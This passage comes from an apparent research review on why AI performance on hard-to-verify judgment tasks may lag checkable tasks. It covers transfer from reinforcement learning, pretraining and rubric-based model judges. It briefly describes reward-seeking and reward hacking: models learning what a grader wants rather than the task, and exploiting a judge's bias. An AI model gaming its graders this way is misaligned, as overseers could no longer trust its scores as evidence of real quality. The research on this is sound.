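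In the experiment where twelve models tried to rebuild a 2018 study, models met more and more of its requirements long before most attempts passed, which shows how progress can stay hidden for years. Some of the late failures came from very small errors in programs that looked mostly right. GPT-4.1 and o3 made mistakes such as leaving out a minus sign, which turned two opponents into partners. The experiment's author suggests that the same may be happening with research ideas. A researcher who discards every idea a model proposes will see no improvement, even if each new generation of models produces ideas that are closer to being usable.

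A calculation shows why this could happen. Suppose a report is acceptable only if it meets all of 20 requirements, and a model meets each one independently with the same probability. If that probability is 65%, the model produces an acceptable report about 0.02% of the time. Raising the probability to 82% increases the share of acceptable reports to only about 2%, but at 95% the share is 36% and at 99% it is 82%. Someone who counted only acceptable reports would see almost no progress for a long time and then a sudden jump.

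The same calculation can also produce a ceiling. Suppose the model meets 19 of the requirements 99% of the time, but the last one is a judgment call that it gets right only 10% of the time. Its average score is almost 95%, but only about 8% of its reports are acceptable, and perfecting the other 19 would raise that only to 10%. To tell a lag from a ceiling, testers would need to track the judgment items separately, because the average can rise a long way on the easy ones. Hong and colleagues raise a similar concern that their own 65% may reflect success on the easier parts of the rubric.

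The Remote Labor Index is the best evidence against a general ceiling on hard-to-verify work. People grade its freelance projects, and the best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about 13 months. But many of these projects are hard to verify mainly because a skilled person has to look at the work. Graders can also compare it with a professional's version, which doesn't exist for an unanswered research question. Rapid progress on the index is therefore weaker evidence about choosing research questions than about producing a good animation.

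Evidence for a lasting ceiling is thin. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* found in August 2026 that open-ended research was still difficult for the best agents, but it calls the findings tentative and describes plans to test more cases, newer models and better set-ups. METR's March study found signs that the quality maintainers care about was improving more slowly than benchmark scores, though this was one of its weaker results. Together with Greenblatt's impression that judgment improves more slowly, this suggests a third possibility, that work graded by judgment keeps improving but falls further behind checkable work. For most work that people can grade reliably, a steady or widening lag fits the evidence better than a ceiling. There is too little evidence to say whether the same is true of posing deep questions or founding new fields.

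The remaining gaps may also be getting harder to measure, because testers can't easily write a rubric item for a weakness they can't describe. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, meaning a system as good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer. Mollick writes that its weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors.

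### What else differs between the tasks

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of a task being hard to check. Such tasks also tend to need new ideas, depend on unwritten context, and take a long time, and any of these could explain part of the gap.

Greenblatt's trials give a rough sense of how much new ideas matter. Models did months of useful work on the two large software projects, but made only between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress on an AI research task that was just as easy to check. In the research task, they had to improve something that people had already optimised well. They had trouble finding good ideas and choosing among them, and spent most of their time on small adjustments. The comparison is imperfect, since anyone would find it harder to improve something that is already good, but the difference is large and a lack of checks can't explain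 it.

Some failures happen on tasks that are trivial to check. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, Ho asked OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas to move an article from Google Docs to two websites. It moved only some of the text, to only one of the sites, and made a mess of the footnotes. The obstacle was probably operating the websites. Ho gave only a 10% chance that an AI would manage the whole job by the end of 2026, even slowly, and a 50% chance by the middle of 2028. A reader commenting on the article by Hong and colleagues wrote that 35.7% of the early failures on the Remote Labor Index involved incomplete or malformed files, which have little to do with taste.

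Missing context is harder to rule out. Maintainers know from years of discussion what a project will accept, and new human contributors usually learn it when their first attempts are sent back. The agents in METR's March study had no chance to revise their work after feedback. But missing context can't explain everything either. Developers of the projects in METR's 2025 trial discuss their work in public, and METR judged that the tasks needed no private knowledge, yet none of the submissions it reviewed was ready to merge. The model that drew Epoch's cluttered chart also had plenty of good examples to copy.

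Length alone is probably not the main obstacle, since models did best on some of the longest tasks, which were large software projects with good tests. But those projects are also easy to divide into small pieces, and a strategy memo or a research plan may not be. To separate these causes, researchers would have to vary them one at a time. For example, they could give agents the same coding task with and without a maintainer's comments, or with and without a test suite, and have the same people grade every version without knowing which was which.

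## Whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to judgment

Developers may not need a verifier for every kind of work. If practice on checkable tasks also improves a model's judgment, its performance on hard-to-verify tasks could catch up without anyone grading them.

### The bootstrapping argument

The argument that skill does carry over has three steps. Developers use reinforcement learning to train a model on an ever wider range of checkable tasks. Doing well on so many different tasks takes general skills, such as planning, noticing mistakes and recovering from them, so the model acquires those skills. They then improve its work on tasks that are hard to check, even though nobody trained it on those tasks.

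Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) predicted in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* that training on thousands of varied, automatically scored tasks would produce models that adapt quickly to new ones. They thought this would require tasks that would take a person about 10,000 years to complete, far more than training sets then contained. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, was trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person roughly six years of non-stop work at five minutes each. They suggested having models rebuild existing software, because a program can compare the copy's behaviour with the original's. Their company, Mechanize, builds training tasks, so they had a commercial interest in the idea, but they doubted that this training would make models competent at high-level management or at planning outside software.

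Some evidence suggests that training on checkable tasks builds general skills. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) trained a small model only on logic puzzles, and the share of hard olympiad mathematics problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%. But mathematics is as checkable as the puzzles, so this doesn't test whether the skills carry over to judgment.

In Dwarkesh Patel's February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei reports "substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't." He compares reinforcement learning with early pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-1 was trained on a narrow body of mostly literary text and was poor at predicting other kinds. GPT-2 was trained on a broad sample of the internet and could do things nobody had taught it, such as continuing a list of house sizes and prices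 in roughly the right pattern. Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is now broadening in the same way, from mathematics contests to code to many other tasks. Patel objected that Amodei was noticeably more confident about checkable tasks, which suggested some doubt about transfer. Amodei replied that transfer might be partial, leaving some hard-to-verify work out of reach.

The comparison with GPT-2 makes the argument look slightly stronger than it is. A broad sample of the internet contains some text of almost every kind that a tester might try. But however many checkable tasks a developer adds, none of them will be hard to verify, so the model still has to generalize to a kind of task it wasn't trained on.

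On the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026, Ryan Greenblatt said he expects transfer from checkable tasks to AI research to be "pretty good, but not amazing", with decisions about large experiments the likeliest weak spot. Greenblatt hopes that skill at learning on the job will carry over. Developers can build many tasks in which a model has to work out an unfamiliar situation, where resources are limited and mistakes set it back. A model that gets good at this could learn its way around a chip factory it never saw in training. As an example of progress, Greenblatt said that models from around early 2025 could understand a large software project perhaps as well as a person does after a day, while current models can match a few weeks' familiarity in about an hour. They still fall well short of someone who has worked on the project for two years.

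Patel doubted that a fast learner could do very well without experience in the field, arguing that a bright graduate put in charge of negotiating with Iran would not know what to do. Greenblatt answered that a fast learner with time to practise and talk to people would do fairly well, because most fields have less to learn than they seem to.

Greenblatt also argues that it is difficult to name a hard-to-verify field in which models have not improved a lot since GPT-4. This is true, but it doesn't show that skill at checkable tasks carried over. Over the same years, developers also improved pretraining, collected more human feedback and paid experts to write training material, any of which could have produced the improvement.

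The argument could also fail if AI becomes extremely good at whatever people put into a benchmark or a training task, while a gap persists between those tasks and real work. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra describes this future in Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), but he thinks it is unlikely and says that reinforcement learning already generalises in practice.

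### What good writing shows

In reply to Amodei, Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on writing itself explains the good prose of current models, without any transfer of skill from checkable tasks. Writing is easy to supervise, and developers have trained models on people's feedback about it or on models' critiques of their own work.

This seems right, but it only removes the best-known example of transfer and doesn't show that transfer fails. To find out whether it does, someone has to train a model only on checkable tasks, without human feedback, and see how its open-ended work changes.

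Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) did almost this in *Where and What to Reward?*. They started with Qwen3-4B-Base, a small Alibaba model that had not yet had this kind of training. They trained copies with the same reinforcement learning method and 5,000 prompts each, varying only the prompts and the scoring. Some copies were trained on questions with answer keys. Others answered ordinary chat requests, and a reward model, which imitates human preferences, scored the replies. The researchers then tested every copy on mathematics and on two benchmarks of open-ended conversation, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. The score on both conversation benchmarks is how often a model judge prefers the copy's answers to those of a fixed comparison model.

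| Training prompts | Scored by | Mathematics (MATH500) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Competition mathematics | Answer key | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Questions from many fields | Answer key | 77.6% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Questions from many fields | Reward model | 78.6% | 47.8% | 73.7% |
| Chat requests | Reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

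Mathematics training alone produced 45% of the gain that chat training did on AlpacaEval 2, and 71% on Arena-Hard, so a good deal carried over without any human feedback. But the remaining gap is large, and training on a larger number of checkable questions did not close it. General-Reasoner-4B, which is the same size and was trained on 46 times as many questions from many fields, scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval 2 and 65.0% on Arena-Hard, about the same as the copy trained on only 5,000 mathematics problems. The pattern also held for a model twice the size. With a different judge, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the gaps were smaller, but the chat-trained copy still led.

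The failure of the extra questions is some evidence against the bootstrapping argument, which depends on breadth, but does not refute it. Most of those questions came from science and technical subjects and had short answers. Yin and colleagues also tested only single replies, while Amodei and Greenblatt have in mind long tasks in which a model acts, makes mistakes and recovers.

The successful transfer may also be less impressive than it looks. Chat training improved mathematics almost as much as mathematics training did, although the reward model had no answer key, and a thousand chat requests produced most of that improvement. This suggests that much of the gain in every run came from the model learning to use abilities it already had. Almost any training can easily raise the score of a model that has never learned to give complete, orderly answers, but a model that already answers well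 would not get these easy gains.

### The same training can help one model and hurt another

Experiments on larger models make transfer look less predictable. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B only on mathematics. With reinforcement learning, its score on CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage, rose from 10.0% to 28.2%, and its score on following exact instructions rose slightly, from 69.2% to 70.0%. Training it instead to copy a larger model's worked solutions to the same kind of problems lowered its instruction-following score to about 42%. Transfer therefore depends heavily on the training method, and reinforcement learning does much less damage. These tests still have answer keys, so they measure breadth of skill more than judgment.

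Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 3 12B on mathematics problems from the same collection. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse, so success on the training tasks did not predict what would happen elsewhere. Some of the difference may come from the starting points, because the Gemma model had already learned to follow instructions and the Qwen model was a base model.

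Cheng and colleagues suggest this happens because reinforcement learning mainly changes how often a model uses each of the reasoning strategies it already has. Training on mathematics would then help with tasks that need the strategies it rewards, and hurt on tasks that need the ones it makes rare. Across 240 questions, the average number of different strategies the Qwen model used per question fell from 3.24 before training to 2.66 after. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy missing from the original model's 16 attempts at the same question, but the original model might have used it if given more attempts.

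If this account is right, the bootstrapping argument also requires that good judgment rely on the same strategies as checkable work. Checking a calculation and going back after an error probably help with both. It is less clear that training on mathematics rewards a habit like asking whether a question is worth answering, since the developer has already chosen the question.

### Whether judgment benefits from reasoning

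In *Alignment is not solved*, from January 2026, Leike discusses Anthropic's lack of progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which Anthropic has labels don't benefit from reasoning, so its scalable oversight techniques, which are meant to help people supervise work they could not judge unaided, don't help with them. If training on checkable tasks mostly teaches models to reason at length, it would do little to improve their performance on these fuzzy tasks.

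Other results partly support the guess. *R2-Write* (2026) compared reasoning models with versions that answer straight away, and found that reasoning helped on two writing benchmarks, but much less than in mathematics. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested something closer to research judgment. Models read short research pitches drawn from published articles and guessed which of four journal tiers had accepted each article. Across eight social sciences, GPT-5.5 was no more accurate with extensive reasoning than with reasoning turned off.

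In management research, where Gong and colleagues tested people as well as models, eleven leading reasoning models averaged 31.1%, compared with 25% for guessing. A majority vote of journal editors and board members got 41.6%, excluding ties. A small Qwen model trained on 4,479 past examples reached 59.2%. Years of progress on checkable tasks had apparently given the leading models very little of this skill, far less than the small model gained from a modest amount of directly relevant data.

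The comparison is somewhat unfair to the leading models. Journal tier is only a proxy for the quality of an idea, and the small model may have learned which topics prestigious journals tend to publish. Even the editors did poorly, so a low score could reflect ignorance of publishing habits more than bad taste.

There is also evidence that reasoning can help with fuzzy work if developers train models to reason about it. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, trained small models to think before answering everyday requests, with a reward model scoring the answers. These models beat otherwise similar ones that answered without thinking by 3 to 7 points on average across three chat benchmarks. They also beat reasoning models trained on mathematics by 10 to 25 points on chat and creative writing. So learning to reason about mathematics doesn't automatically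 teach a model to reason well about everyday requests.

Leike's guess also applies only to tasks with labels, which may be unrepresentative. Labels are easiest to collect for questions a person can answer at a glance, and long reasoning adds little there. Reasoning might help far more with deciding whether twenty experiments together show that a model is safe. Nobody has reliable labels for that, so the guess is hard to test on the tasks where it matters most.

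### Transfer that nobody can measure

When a task has no reliable grader, a developer can't easily check whether skill has carried over to it. Bowkis and colleagues give an example in which the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly. The developer can't grade such experiments well, so the model instead practises a training proxy, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests. But if those tests measure honesty poorly, a model could predict their results perfectly and still design bad experiments. To discover this, the developer would have to grade the experiments, which the proxy was meant to avoid.

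The opposite results for Qwen and Gemma show why plausibility isn't enough. Cheng and colleagues could tell which model had got worse because their tests had answers. Without those answers, they would have seen only the same encouraging rise in both models' mathematics scores.

Training on a wider range of tasks might also teach an AI to seek reward in a way that looks like judgment. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to explore when training favours reasoning about how to get a high score over reasoning about the task itself. It hypothesises that more varied training makes this reward-seeking more likely. In the model, even a very rare tendency to seek reward can become dominant if the tasks are varied enough, though a toy model can show only that the effect is possible. An AI that had learned to work out what its grader wants would do well on any fuzzy task that people grade,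 but its high scores would be weak evidence of good judgment on tasks where the graders are wrong.

Existing transfer may also weaken. A commenter on *Alignment is not solved* points out that human writing currently pairs checkable work with judgment. For instance, mathematicians publish proofs together with explanations, so models can learn what a good explanation of a proof looks like. Once models work on problems beyond anything people have written about, they have fewer such examples to learn from, and developers have to rely more on people's preferences.

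Several indirect tests remain. One is to use tasks that experts can grade but other people can't. Researchers can train a model with the non-experts' feedback, or with none, and use the experts' verdicts to check whether its answers are right. Another is to use questions that have since been settled, such as those from finished research projects, as Bowkis and colleagues propose. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a related test, in which a model trained on the scientific community's response to papers also became better at predicting the response to later papers. Versions trained only on computer science also made better predictions in other fields. The skill did transfer, but only to predicting the same kind of approval, which can favour mistaken ideas, as it would have favoured papers about the aether in 1880.

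Researchers could also study models' internals to learn what carries over and why, and use that to predict transfer without grading the final task. Bowkis and colleagues list this as an open research problem. Until someone solves it, evidence for transfer has to come from tasks that people can eventually grade. Good results on those tasks would justify some trust in models on similar tasks, but much less on questions that experts get wrong.

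## Whether larger pretraining supplies the missing judgment

If judgment carries over poorly from checkable tasks, it has to come from somewhere else. In the April 2026 essay for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt suggests that a model's taste in a field comes mostly from pretraining or from reinforcement learning in that same field. In fields where developers have done little reinforcement learning, judgment would then improve only as fast as pretraining does. Greenblatt guesses that pretraining progresses two to three times more slowly than AI overall. Greenblatt calls this "one story" and gives no measurements for it.

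Still, the story predicts that for each year of overall AI progress, judgment in the neglected fields will advance by four to six months, and so fall another six to eight months behind. Taste in code should improve faster than taste in diplomacy, because companies train heavily on code. Extra reinforcement learning on an existing pretrained model should do little for judgment in other fields, but a jump in pretraining should improve judgment in many fields at once, including some nobody at the company had thought about. Greenblatt expected unusually fast pretraining progress in 2026, and thought poor judgment might improve quickly as a result.

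### What text offers that a pass-or-fail score doesn't

Human writing is full of judgments. Referees explain why a paper falls short, maintainers reject code, and historians argue about whether a general should have retreated. A model predicting how such a text continues has to guess what the writer will object to, and the next word shows whether it guessed right. Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) lists fashion advice, Ming dynasty politics and Harry Potter fan fiction among the thousands of subjects that models picked up this way without developers targeting them.

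Pretraining also gives much more feedback for the same amount of computing. A Dwarkesh Podcast essay makes the comparison in bits, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. If a model passes a test with probability *p*, the result can teach it at most

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits.

A pass-or-fail grade gives 1 bit of information when the model passes half the time, about 0.47 bits when it passes 10% of the time, and about 0.08 bits at 1%. The length of the attempt doesn't matter, so grading a month of work teaches the model no more than grading a one-line answer at the same pass rate. Showing the model the correct answer, as pretraining does for every token, gives −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the pass rate. That is 3.3 bits at 10% and 6.6 bits at 1%, so a weaker model learns more from being shown the answer and less from being graded.

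Ord applies this to whole training runs. In pretraining, a token carries at most about 16 bits, and perhaps 3 once the model predicts well. Reasoning models around the time of OpenAI's o1 wrote about 10,000 tokens before getting a single pass or fail, or less than 0.0001 bits per token. An agent working on a long software task might write a million tokens before getting one. By these estimates, pretraining provides between 30,000 and 3 million times as much information per token as training on pass-or-fail results.

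The ratio makes reinforcement learning look worse than it should, because the bits are not equally useful. Ord concedes that the exact wording of a hasty forum comment is worth very little, while knowing whether a task succeeded is nearly always useful. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an openly speculative essay, adds that reinforcement learning can produce strong gains in as few as ten training steps, which would be very strange if only the number of bits mattered. It suggests that most of what pretraining teaches is noise for any one task, whereas the single bit from a test concerns only that task.

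That is a good defence of reinforcement learning, but it does little to show that training will produce judgment. A precisely aimed signal improves the skill it targets, but not necessarily others. Ord's example is DeepMind's early game-playing agents, where training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay adds a reason to expect trouble with judgment in particular. A model can reach a correct answer by thinking about the problem or by matching it to a familiar type, and both earn the same reward. Matching is more common among the attempts, so training makes it more common still.

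Reinforcement learning may also become too expensive to scale. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates that it takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from giving a model 100 times more compute when it answers. Matching each tenfold increase in answering compute therefore requires a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning. Ord combines this with outside estimates that 1,000 times more answering compute is worth about 100 times more training compute, which was roughly the step between successive GPT models up to GPT-4. One more such step would then take about a million times more reinforcement learning. These figures come from o1 and o3, and better methods may have changed them, but they suggest why developers might return to pretraining.

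### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or sharpen them?

The stronger claim that reinforcement learning adds no new abilities, even in the domain it trains on, became popular in 2025. If that is true, any good judgment a model will ever show must already be present after pretraining.

The main evidence came from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025). *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* compared models trained on checkable rewards with their base models, the same models before that training. Each model made many attempts at every problem, and was scored by pass@*k*, the share of problems it solved at least once in *k* attempts. With a large *k*, this measure can reveal abilities that rarely show. For example, a model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

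The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 very hard grade-school problems that it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. Training had made the model more reliable on some of the problems it could already solve, but unable to solve others.

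The reply was that most of these training runs were too short. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) describes the best-known version of this reply, ProRL, which reported that prolonged training let a model solve problems that its base model could not solve even with extensive sampling.

Later work on released models mostly supports Yue's position. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 trained models, including a version of ProRL, with the reasoning models they started from. Most of the gains came from finishing within the length limit or from being right more often. Problems that the base had answered wrongly in all eight tries added at most 2.1 percentage points, after subtracting the problems that only the base could solve. For ProRL on physics, finishing in time accounted for the whole gain at the length limit used in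 training. However, ProRL's gain from previously unsolved problems rises to 6.7 points if these include problems on which the base sometimes ran out of room. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 problems that a small model got right only after training, and its base solved all of them within 64 attempts.

Controlled experiments had different results. Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on invented rules for rewriting strings of letters, then gave it problems whose step-by-step solutions were too long for the space allowed. On the hardest ones, the base model failed in all 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts, because it had learned to merge several legal steps into one. The same thing happened when a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model simplified logic circuits.

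Some of the other evidence for new abilities is weaker. *KARL* (2026) reports a search agent that did better in two attempts than its base model did in sixteen, but base models often need hundreds of attempts to catch up. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports higher success even at 256 attempts, but a teacher had supplied guidance on the hardest examples, so reinforcement learning did not find the new methods unaided.

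*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these results. Qu taught small models two operations on five-digit strings, rotating the digits by one place and adding three to the first digit, and then used reinforcement learning to train them to combine the two. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model could do each operation perfectly but never combined them correctly, even after reinforcement learning. After it had seen 100 worked examples of the combination, it succeeded 6.4% of the time, and the same reinforcement learning raised that to 45.2%. A Gemma model reached 47.6% without any worked examples of the combination. According to its logs, it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems by luck beforehand, which was apparently enough for reinforcement learning to start working.

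Reinforcement learning can build new skills from existing ones, but only if some attempts succeed first. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) likewise finds that a model learns a new behaviour only when the number of groups of attempts containing a success passes a threshold. Below it, training only strengthens existing behaviour. Pretraining largely determines whether a model starts above the threshold.

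Pretraining matters more for judgment than for mathematics, but it is also less likely to be enough. Suppose a pretrained model produces one excellent answer in 256 tries. In mathematics, a verifier could pick out that answer, and training could make answers like it common. When the task is to propose an experiment, somebody has to recognise the good proposal among 255 others, which takes the judgment the model lacks. Larger pretraining solves the problem by itself only if it makes good proposals common.

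### The large training runs

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in 2025, looked like a natural test of larger pretraining. According to Ord, it used about ten times as much pretraining as its predecessor, and OpenAI then quietly retired it. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026, Greenblatt said that people at OpenAI thought it "a bit of a bust" and mentioned rumours of other disappointing large runs. This is weaker evidence against pretraining than it sounds, because a tenfold increase is only half a step if each earlier GPT step took a hundredfold increase. Patel's understanding, also from rumours, is that subtle bugs spoiled many of the big runs. If so, they are little guide to what a sound run would have achieved.

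The larger models of 2026 did much better, but size may not be the reason. Greenblatt estimates that Anthropic's Mythos used a little over 1,000 times the training compute of GPT-3. If GPT-4 used about 100 times as much as GPT-3, Mythos used a little over ten times as much as GPT-4, which is not far from GPT-4.5's increase over GPT-4. These estimates are rough, but a difference in raw compute can't easily explain why Mythos succeeded and GPT-4.5 disappointed. Developers had also improved their data, methods and reinforcement learning between the two models. Prices per token have risen little since GPT-4, which Greenblatt takes as a sign that developers have enlarged their models slowly, partly to run more experiments.

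Judgment improved over this period. Greenblatt said in August that models could match mediocre machine learning researchers and that their taste was getting better. But under the hypothesis, this improvement could come from larger pretraining or from reinforcement learning, which companies do plenty of in machine learning. The rise from 65% to 82% between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 on Epoch AI's own work could also have either cause. It would be evidence against Greenblatt's explanation if both versions came from one pretraining run and Anthropic did not train on similar tasks, and evidence for it if 5.2 had a new pretraining run.

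A proper test would give two pretrained models of different sizes identical further training, then compare their judgment in fields which that training left out. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on a very small scale, though in mathematics. Increasing a model from 1 to 4 billion parameters improved its starting score but not the amount it gained from reinforcement learning. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical text to the smaller model's pretraining made the gain substantially larger.

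### More data or better data

The result from Bansal and colleagues suggests that size may be the wrong thing to wait for in pretraining. Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han reached a similar view in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026). They trained small models using different combinations of public model designs and text datasets from 2019 to 2025, and measured how much less computing each combination needed to reach a given score. Newer data cut the computing needed by a factor of 12.0, and newer designs by a factor of 3.7.

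The two factors overlap. Their product is about 44, but Patel and Han's figure for the joint improvement, 1.57 times a year, compounds to only about 15 over six years. Data still accounts for most of that improvement. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests, with wide uncertainty, that most progress in training efficiency may come from data quality.

It is unclear how much of this applies to judgment. Patel and Han scored their models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice, and warn that careful data selection may matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to absorb poor text as well as good. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) attributes the gains to better filtering and better synthetic data, which machine learning researchers can produce without expertise in other fields. But Patel and Han did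 not test synthetic data, and filtering is limited by the amount of text on the internet.

If data is what matters, developers could try to add text that records good judgment, such as referee reports or a research group's internal debates. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that training on selected material between pretraining and reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on hard, unfamiliar reasoning tasks, using the same amount of compute. This gives some reason for hope, but those tasks had checkable answers, so the researchers could tell which material helped. Developers have no equally clear way to tell which of two collections of memos would do more to improve a model's strategic judgment.

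### Where imitation runs out

Ord expects models that learn from human text to improve quickly until they approach the best human work and more slowly after that, just as a poor country can grow fast by copying richer ones until it catches up. The best human work need not be a hard ceiling, because a model that has read the arguments of every field, which no person has, may combine them in ways nobody has tried. Reaching the level of a good human expert would also close most of the present gap.

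Text records expert judgment incompletely. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay notes that even when the training text explains how to do a task, it leaves out the thinking people use to notice and correct their mistakes. Papers describe the experiment that worked but seldom mention the ones the team considered and dropped, even though choosing among them was the difficult part.

Text also records what people approved of, including the errors they shared. Pretraining on the physics papers of 1880 would have taught a model to write as if the aether existed, and so would training on grades from physicists of the time. The same papers contained measurements that a good enough reasoner might have used to doubt the theory, but pretraining would have rewarded the model for predicting what the physicists wrote next.

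## Whether model judges can make open-ended tasks trainable

Developers can also train directly on open-ended tasks, using a model judge in place of the missing verifier. If this works, reinforcement learning could improve medical advice, fiction and research plans without waiting for skills to transfer from mathematics or for better pretraining.

### How an opinion becomes a reward

The training step is the same as for checkable tasks, except that a model judge scores the answers. The judge follows written instructions and reasons about the answers. It then either scores each one against a list of criteria, called a rubric, or picks the better of two.

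Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used a separate rubric for every question. A strong model that had seen a reference answer wrote 7 to 20 criteria and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The judge decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

The weights were 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls avoided. A rubric with two essential criteria and one of each other kind has a total weight of 3.9. An answer that misses one essential criterion and the optional one scores 2.6/3.9, or about 0.67. A variant in which the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10 did slightly better overall.

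*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model judge built at the Chinese company DeepSeek. The judge writes principles suited to the question, criticises each answer against them, and then gives scores. DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning on existing preference data, with a reward of 1 when it scored the preferred answer highest and −1 when it didn't. Its verdicts could therefore be checked against past preferences during training. Good principles helped, but models didn't reliably write good ones. On one set of difficult comparisons, Google's Gemma 2 was right 59.1% of the time without principles, 64.0% with its own, and 68.0% with principles that researchers had kept because they led to correct verdicts. GPT-4o gained nothing from its own principles.

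The DeepSeek judge writes different principles each time, so a developer can collect many judgments of the same answer and add up the scores. As with human graders, this removes noise but leaves bias. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise. If these vary independently between answers, with a variance of 1 for quality, 1 for bias and 2 for noise, the highest-scoring of eight answers is on average 0.71 standard deviations above a typical answer in both quality and bias. Averaging away all the noise raises both figures to about 1.01, so the selected answer is better but also benefits more from the judge's bias.

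A model can also judge its own work, as in the self-critique that the Chinese lab Moonshot used to train Kimi K2 in 2025. OpenAI reportedly went further with a "universal verifier" that rates answers automatically, even in creative writing, and also used it for the model that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. These claims come from The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely*, which relays reporting by The Information. The article gives no results for creative writing, and a proof has a much clearer standard than a story, so the medal is weak evidence that the verifier works on open-ended tasks.

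### Gains that people confirmed

The best-known result for rubrics comes from HealthBench, a test of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Gunjal and colleagues report that a model trained with rubrics scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on a judge's plain 1-to-10 ratings. But GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the final test, so a model that had only learned to produce answers GPT-4o-mini rates highly would also have scored well. The gain was 7% on a multiple-choice science test with an answer key.

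In two other experiments, people judged the results. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), Goel, Hazra and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to plan research. Another model extracted a research goal and a rubric of ten things a good plan would need from each of 6,872 machine learning papers. The Qwen model wrote plans for these goals, and a frozen copy of it graded them against the rubric. For 100 new goals, 25 experts then compared the model's plans from before and after training, with three experts per goal and 45 minutes per comparison. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time. When all three agreed, it won 31 times and lost twice. But the average score rose only from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10, and the experts read the plans without carrying them out.

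This is the most relevant result for research judgment, because planning experiments is close to what models did badly in Epoch AI's trials. It covers only part of the skill, because the goals came from published papers, so someone had already decided they were worth pursuing.

In the other experiment, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026, *Rubric Curriculum RL*) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to write short fiction, with a frozen copy of the model as the judge. The judge compared stories in pairs, and each story's reward was the share of comparisons it won. Training began with one criterion and added another every 100 steps, with half the weight on the newest. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories, and on average preferred the trained model's 70.5% of the time. Training used no human feedback or stronger judge.

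Both models started well below the best models of their time, which probably left room for easy gains. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, the fiction model raised its win rate against an untrained model twice its size from 12.1% to 40.0%, so it still lost most of the time. The planning model remained behind GPT-5. These experiments show that a model can improve at open-ended work by grading itself, but not that the best models can.

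### Why quality rises and then falls

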